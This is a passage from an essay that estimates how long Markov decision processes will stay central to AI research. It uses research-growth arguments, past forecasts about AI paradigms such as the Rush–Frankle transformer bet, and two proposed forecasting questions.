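If research grows fast, the starting date hardly matters, because nearly all the work is recent. If the total amount of research doubles every ten years, about 99% of it dates from after 1957 and 92% from after 1989.

A doubling time of ten years is not an extreme assumption. The fall in the age of the works that AI papers cite is consistent with a field growing by 8% to 15% a year, or doubling every five to nine years.

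When age is measured in research effort, the Lindy effect disappears in calendar years, as Ord's analysis predicts. The median remaining life is one more doubling of cumulative research, so a formalism that has been through nearly all the research done so far has about ten years left, whether it dates from 1957 or 1989. This corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 6.9% a year.

The methods and formalisms in the last section's table led for a combined 197 years. At 6.9% a year, with a replacement taking over each time, we would expect about 14 of these leads to have ended, but only five did. The table favours long-lived items, which explains some of the difference. Even so, measuring age by all research effort seems to predict that leads will end too soon.

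Total research effort may be a poor measure of the age of MDPs because most research doesn't look for an alternative to them. A paper on image recognition adds to the total, but it isn't an attempt to find a better model of repeated choice. The group working on history processes is small. A fairer measure would count only work that might produce a rival, including work in economics and control engineering. Such work may have grown more slowly than the field.

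Another reason is that good ideas may get harder to find. Alexander suggests that fields attract more researchers as the easy discoveries run out, and that the two trends roughly balance, so advances keep coming at about the same intervals. If so, research must grow exponentially to keep the hazard rate constant, and the record of past replacements would be a better guide to that rate than the number of researchers.

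### Fahrbach's case for recent theories

Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, uses the growth of research to object to Laudan's list of abandoned theories. He starts from the estimate that scientists have done at least 80% of all scientific work since 1950, and claims that practically all of our most successful theories have been stable throughout that time. The pessimistic induction's older examples are therefore poor evidence about theories that have survived so much research.

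*Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, an earlier abstract of his argument, adds that a theory becomes more successful as more of its predictions agree with observations. Surviving a period with a lot of research should therefore raise our confidence in a theory more than surviving a period with little.

Fahrbach's argument and the effort clock both start from the fact that MDPs have survived nearly all the AI research done so far, and that the next 30 years may bring seven times as much. They differ on how much that survival should reassure us about the research to come. Under Gott's rule, something that has survived a given amount of research has an even chance of surviving the same amount again. Fahrbach would expect a theory to do better, because its being true would explain why nobody has refuted it, and a true theory should survive any amount of research.

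A formalism could have a similar advantage if it is the natural way to describe some kind of problem, as arithmetic is for counting. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that MDPs are permanent in this sense, and otherwise uses the one-in-eight figure, would give them a 30% chance of lasting another 30 years. But a better tool can replace a useful one without refuting it, so the argument is weaker for formalisms than for theories.

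Relying on how recent most research is also has a problem, because if science grows at a steady exponential rate, the latest 59 years always contain the same share of all the work done so far. A physicist in 1890 could have argued that most science was recent and that the aether had survived it. Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, calls Fahrbach's approach a tacit appeal to epistemic privilege, meaning that it treats recent theories as exempt from what happened to older ones. Fahrbach can correctly reply that the absolute amount of testing is now much larger, but the amount still to come is also much larger.

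Fahrbach also distinguishes the claim that a theory will keep making successful predictions of a familiar kind from the claim that it will succeed with new kinds of prediction too. The first claim is safer, and the distinction applies well to MDPs. They will probably still work for maintenance schedules and stock control in 2056, because those problems haven't changed much since the 1950s. Their record on those problems is much weaker evidence of how well they will work for agents that run for weeks with no short state to rely on.

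### What faster research would do to the estimate

All the figures in the table assume steady growth, but Alexander expects research to grow even faster once AI systems contribute to it. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait for the next paradigm.

AI systems already do some pieces of research, including the hardness proofs in Grand-Clément's notes and GPT-6 Astra's edits to a small model's weights. But neither these examples nor benchmark scores measure how much faster the field as a whole is moving. In Astral Codex Ten's account, a team from Wharton predicted in early 2026 that a widely used graph of AI capabilities from the research organisation METR would level off, but the next model released did not fit the prediction. A more capable model could speed up research a great deal, or it could write code quickly while researchers still have to wait for experiments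 to finish.

The estimate based on research effort depends heavily on how much AI increases the amount of research. Suppose that research would double every ten years without AI, and that AI makes the amount done in each of the next 30 years twice what it would otherwise have been. To last those 30 years, MDPs would have to survive 14 times as much research as has been done so far, instead of 7 times, and their chance of lasting would fall from 12.5% to about 7%. If AI increased the amount tenfold, the chance would be about 1.4%.

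These calculations assume that work done by AI is as likely to displace MDPs as work done by people, but it could be less likely. Language models are trained on decades of papers that begin by defining an MDP, and they already tend to cite older works than human authors do. A model asked to set up a problem may well use an MDP, and researchers may have little reason to object.

Companies may also become more conservative. Alexander argues that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms as long as larger language models keep producing better results. He expects them to wait until progress stops before trying the alternatives they already have. This would protect the methods the laboratories use now, which include policy gradients but not necessarily MDPs.

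On the other hand, AI could make it much easier to switch from MDPs to history processes. MDPs have the advantage of a large stock of theorems, and nobody has worked out which of them hold for history processes. A system that proves theorems well could do much of that work in months. AI could also translate old software and teaching material, which people would otherwise rewrite by hand.

Easier proofs seem more likely to weaken the MDP's position in theory than older work in the training data is to preserve it, because researchers who want a different formalism can ask for one, though most may never ask. Researchers could test now whether AI systems default to MDPs by giving several of them a set of decision problems, some with no short state, and counting how often they write down an MDP without being told to.

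## Published forecasts and wagers about AI paradigms, and how they turned out

Alexander's estimates of when the next AI paradigm will arrive date from 2026, so nobody can check them yet. Other people have made similar forecasts since 2017, and some are now old enough to judge. None is about MDPs, but they show how people have gone wrong when predicting the end of something AI depends on.

### Early forecasts that deep learning would give way

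In September 2017 Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularise backpropagation three decades earlier, told Axios that he was now "deeply suspicious" of it, according to an extract in *What Neural Nets Really Are* (Briggs). His view was "throw it all away and start again", and he thought real progress would probably require entirely new methods. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) adds that other scientists at the same conference thought backpropagation still had a core role.

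Nine years later the other scientists look right, since engineers still train nearly all neural networks by backpropagation. Hinton gave no date, so he hasn't been proved wrong. He doesn't seem to have thought the method had achieved little, since he told the writer Martin Ford in an interview that AI had already done great things and so couldn't all be hype. Part of his objection may have been biological, because he later told Radical Ventures that backpropagation is most likely not how the brain processes information. He may well be right about the brain, but backpropagation can still suit computers.

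On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a long list of dated predictions, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. He predicted that the "generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that someone was already working on it and that papers about it had already appeared. He based his dates on more than forty years of watching how fast research ideas, hype and products spread.

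In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts this forecast as a success. Language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the paper that introduced the transformer had come out in June 2017. He admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

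Brooks deserves credit for the date and for expecting that the next big thing had already been published. But language models are a kind of deep learning, so it is hard to agree that they are "beyond" it. On the ordinary reading of that word, the prediction is still open, and it will come true only if something else is generally agreed to be the next big thing by the end of 2027.

He had also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would run stories saying that the era of deep learning was over. This came true in January 2019, when *MIT Technology Review* suggested in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) that the era might be ending. The magazine had downloaded the abstract of every paper in the artificial-intelligence section of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, up to November 2018, and counted how often certain words appeared each year.

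Words connected with rule-based systems, such as "logic" and "constraint", had declined the most, while "data" and "network" had grown. Neural networks had pulled away from their competitors after 2012, and reinforcement learning had risen quickly after AlphaGo's victories. So the count showed deep learning gaining ground, and the forecast of its end came from somewhere else. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Hao that a different technique had reigned in each decade:

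| Decade | Leading technique, in Hao's account |
|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks |
| 1970s | Symbolic approaches |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks |
| 2000s | Support vector machines |
| 2010s | Neural networks again |

Domingos expected another change of paradigm in the 2020s. The decade isn't over, but so far there is no sign of one. *The Pulse of AI Research* (2026), one person's analysis of four sections of the same archive, covers about 106,000 papers from fifteen months, so plenty of people are looking for something new. Yet TechTarget (2026) reports that *MIT Technology Review*, in its list of the ten things that matter in AI in 2026, suggested that language models might be followed by more language models, or "LLMs+".

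### Forecasts about the route to general AI

In an August 2019 interview, Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave probabilities when asked how far artificial general intelligence (AGI) would depart from the techniques of the time. AI Impacts published the interview as *Conversation with Adam Gleave*.

| What AGI would need | Probability |
|---|---|
| Small variants of current techniques, plus more computing power | 10–20% |
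| Anything a typical researcher of 2019 could follow in a PhD thesis, including small variants | 40–50% |
| Something radically different, such as theory amounting to a new field of mathematics | About 50% |

Since the second row includes the first, Gleave's estimates imply a probability of roughly 20% to 40% for new algorithms that a researcher from 2019 would still understand. These algorithms might not use backpropagation. But he thought an AGI based on deep learning and reinforcement learning could be explained even to someone from the 1970s, when MDPs were already well known. A big change in methods could therefore leave the older mathematics in place.

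He doubted the techniques of 2019 for two main reasons. The techniques had serious weaknesses, including poor memory, a need for too much data, and difficulty applying what they learned in one setting to another. AI had also been through several fads, such as expert systems, and he thought it would be surprising if the current one happened to be right. But he also found it somewhat plausible that 10,000 times as much computing power would make the existing algorithms much more capable.

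Nobody can score these probabilities until people agree that AGI exists. Language models have since become much better at transferring skills between tasks, mostly through larger versions of techniques Gleave would have recognised. That should probably raise the first row's probability somewhat, but his doubts about memory still apply.

Many researchers still share his scepticism. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers, with a survey of 475 people. According to van der Weij, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The Decoder reports that the panel saw several weaknesses in current systems, including poor long-term planning and an inability to learn continuously. Critics of the MDP also emphasise the second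 weakness.

The respondents weren't a random sample, so the margin of error for a random sample, about four percentage points, doesn't apply. 67% came from universities and 19% from companies, so the survey is weaker evidence of what the people who build the largest models think. The question also covered all current approaches, not only language models, and set no date. Respondents could answer "very unlikely" because they expected one extra component or because they expected the whole field to start again.

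Brooks predicts that researchers will explore artificial neurons quite unlike the simple units that today's networks inherited from 1960, but that no clear winner will emerge by 2036. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is more hopeful. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him as betting that there is another architecture to find that will be as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs, but the quotation gives no date.

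### LeCun's deadline for language models

In January 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that a new paradigm for AI architectures would emerge within three to five years. According to the Forum's transcript, he based this on limitations of current systems, which he called useful but hard to control. In remarks quoted by Vulcan Post, he gave the language-model paradigm a "shelf life" of three to five years. He thought nobody in their right mind would still use such models within five years, "at least not as the central component of an AI system".

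The first of these deadlines falls in January 2028 and the last in January 2030. So far language models have become more central, since they now run software tools and write much of the code at AI companies. LeCun hasn't changed his mind. In January 2026 he called the industry "completely LLM-pilled" and argued that language models had succeeded because language is easy, while robots still can't do housework (Fortune (2026)). He has a commercial interest in being right, because by then he had left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

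LeCun's qualification about the "central component" could make his forecast hard to judge in 2030. Brooks expects engineers to surround language models with a lot of other machinery to keep them under control. If a language model proposes actions and a separate model of the physical world rejects most of them, LeCun and his critics could each say that their preferred component was the central one.

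### The Rush–Frankle wager

The best-known bet on an AI architecture will be settled on 1 January 2027. Jonathan Frankle, who was at Harvard when he made the bet, wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art on that day in "most benchmarked tasks" in language processing. Otherwise, Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Hugging Face wins. Manifold's play-money prediction market on the bet, *Is attention all you need?*, reproduces these terms.

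Potts (2022) asked Rush about the bet in an October 2022 podcast episode. Rush had been preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that nothing important had changed in their core structure. He took the other side of the bet partly because he was interested in S4, a new kind of model, and partly because he wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still invent something radically different.

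But Rush already expected to lose. Training a very large model means planning years ahead, which discourages people from trying an unproven design. Chip makers may then build hardware to suit transformers, which makes new designs even harder to try. Rush described the bet as being as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. The same could be said of a bet on MDPs, because they also benefit from years of other people's work.

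With less than three months left, Frankle looks very likely to win. In a November 2025 copy of the page, the 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave transformers 98%. Traders on Manifold were much less sure, at 56% in August 2025 and 64% the following April. One trader stopped betting on Rush because he expected researchers to spend the next few years on training methods such as GRPO rather than on new architectures.

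One can compare these forecasts by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if Frankle wins and 0 if Rush wins. Lower scores are better. If Frankle wins, the 98% forecast scores 0.0004 and the 64% forecast scores 0.13. If Rush wins, they score 0.96 and 0.41. The Metaculus forecast would therefore score 0.13 better than the other if Frankle wins, but 0.55 worse if Rush wins.

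The lower figure on Manifold may partly reflect doubt about what "Transformer-like" means. S4 is a state-space model, which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token, whereas a transformer's attention uses all the earlier tokens. Hybrid models such as Jamba combine state-space and attention layers. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed the alternatives and asked where "pure attention-based transformers" might be surpassed, but a hybrid could surpass those and still be transformer-like.

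Another market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which stood at 44% in February 2026, has a rule set in advance for classifying hybrids. A hybrid counts as a transformer only if attention layers hold more than half of the parameters in the layers that combine information from different tokens. A model with 8 attention layers and 24 state-space layers of the same size would not count, because attention has only a quarter of those parameters.

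Even this rule is ambiguous, because it counts linear attention, a simplified version, as attention, and many state-space layers can be rewritten as linear attention. For example, a layer might store one number, halve it at each step and add the new input. After inputs of 4, 2 and 6, it holds 8. Multiplying the three inputs by ¼, ½ and 1 and adding the results also gives 8. The same layer can therefore be described as updating a summary or as attending to past inputs. If the second description counts, all 32 layers of the hybrid are attention.

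According to a comment on the Manifold page, Rush said that a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, counts as a transformer if those parts are transformers. In 2022 he was less sure about diffusion models, which produce an answer by gradually removing noise, and said he would have to discuss them with Frankle. Companies often keep their designs secret, so Rush and Frankle may not know what the leading models contain.

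The distinction matters somewhat for MDPs because a state-space layer's next summary depends only on its present summary and the new token. A model built entirely from such layers would therefore work from a compact state, as an agent in an MDP does. If Rush had clearly won, compact states would have mattered more in leading systems, but as a feature of the network rather than as a way of stating the problem.

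### Mistakes that recur

The transformer illustrates the most important forecasting mistake, assuming that a revolution in one part of AI will replace the parts beneath it. "Attention Is All You Need" had introduced the transformer three months before Hinton called for a fresh start, and the new network learned by backpropagation. A psychologist told MIT Technology Review that "literally everything" in deep learning is based on backpropagation. A forecaster could make the same mistake about MDPs by treating every new training algorithm as a threat to the formalism.

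Domingos's argument shows how easily people see a regular pattern in a short history. If the technique changed at all five boundaries between decades, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 6 in 7 chance, or 86%, that it will change again. But if shifts come once every twenty years on average, as in the history that divides AI into four paradigms, the chance of at least one in a given decade is only 39%. Hao's word count can't be used to choose between the two figures, because its data begin in 1993 and cover only the last two boundaries.

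Qualifications also tend to disappear as a forecast spreads. On the day of publication, the subheading of *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* said that the era of deep learning "is coming to an end". The magazine later softened this to "may come to an end", but Robitzki's *The Era of Deep Learning Is Coming to an End* had already repeated the stronger version in its headline. Robitzki also told readers that enthusiasm for machine learning seemed to be dying down, although the count of papers did not show this.

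Brooks scores his own predictions, so he decides afterwards what their words meant. It would be safer to have someone else do the scoring. He accepted language models as something beyond deep learning, which suited his prediction. For other predictions he uses a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but fall short of what their promoters had promised. This strict reading also suits him. But he doesn't always choose the reading that favours him. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, relaxes his definition of a driverless taxi to include cars that people can assist remotely, which makes his prediction of slow progress less likely to succeed.

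Many of Brooks's predictions also give only a year that something will happen "no earlier than." Such a prediction can't fail if the thing never happens, and Brooks expects to mark his two remaining Mars predictions as "not wrong" for this reason. His forecast of 2023 to 2027 for the next big thing was bolder because it would have been wrong if the next big thing had come either before or after those years.

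Gleave may have made a different mistake. His probabilities were careful, but they depend on an event that people may never agree has happened. Another Manifold question, on whether transformers are enough for AGI, has the same weakness because its outcome depends on statements from leading researchers, who already disagree.

Most of these forecasters expected change sooner than it has come. Those who made forecasts about expert systems in the 1980s made the opposite mistake by expecting the leading technology to keep growing. These few cases can't establish a general bias, particularly since the press is more likely to report on a famous scientist who wants to start again than on one who expects more of the same.

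### Two questions about MDPs

Gauthier's guess has several of these faults, since he didn't say what "obsolete" meant or who would judge. A better question specifies a source that will still exist, a threshold, a date, and a rule for the awkward cases. It also helps to ask the question about the present and see whether two people give the same answer.

The first question concerns citation:

> Among main-conference papers in the NeurIPS proceedings whose abstracts contain "reinforcement learning", will the share whose full text contains "Markov decision process" be at least half as large for 2036 as for 2025?

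The question resolves on 30 June 2037, based on the published proceedings. Comparing the two years avoids guessing today's share, which nobody seems to have measured. If 600 of 1,000 such papers contained the phrase in 2025, the threshold would be 30%. If 1,400 of 5,000 contained it in 2036, the share would be 28% and the answer would be no, even though the number of papers containing the phrase had more than doubled.

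The phrase should count when it appears within "partially observable Markov decision process" or in the list of references. Hao's chart had a line for "Markov methods", but that broad label could include hidden Markov models, which have lost their lead in speech recognition for reasons unrelated to Markov decision processes. If NeurIPS no longer exists, the judges should use ICML, another large machine-learning conference, for both years. If fewer than 100 papers qualify in 2036, they should cancel the question.

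This test is easy to pass, because a paper that mentions MDPs only to criticise them would count. The judges could also read 200 matching papers from each year and report how many state their own problem as an MDP. That would measure the second sense of "in use", but it takes more work and judgement.

The second question concerns leading systems:

> This question covers technical reports first published in 2030 that introduce a general-purpose AI model and describe how its developers trained it. Will at least five of the ten with the most Google Scholar citations on 31 December 2031 describe training in which a learned estimate of future reward from one step helps to score an earlier step?

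The wording refers to the part of MDP theory that GRPO dropped. A model trained only with GRPO counts as a no, as DeepSeek's R1 would. PPO counts as a yes if λ is below 1 and as a no if γ and λ are both 1, the usual settings for reasoning problems. A report that doesn't give enough detail to tell also counts as a no. Two readers should classify each report separately, and a third should settle disagreements. If fewer than ten reports qualify, the threshold should be half of those that do.

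Companies that publish their training methods may differ from those that don't, so the ten reports would probably over-represent open models. An early date partly makes up for this, because researchers could repeat the question every year and have several results before 2038, when Gauthier's guess can first be checked.

A yes also wouldn't show that leading systems rely on a short state that recurs, because an agent can estimate future reward from its entire history, as in the history process. The question tests whether these systems still use the relation in the Bellman equation. Requiring a short, recurring state would test the MDP more directly, but the answer today would almost certainly be no for every language model, and the question would become whether MDPs will come back.
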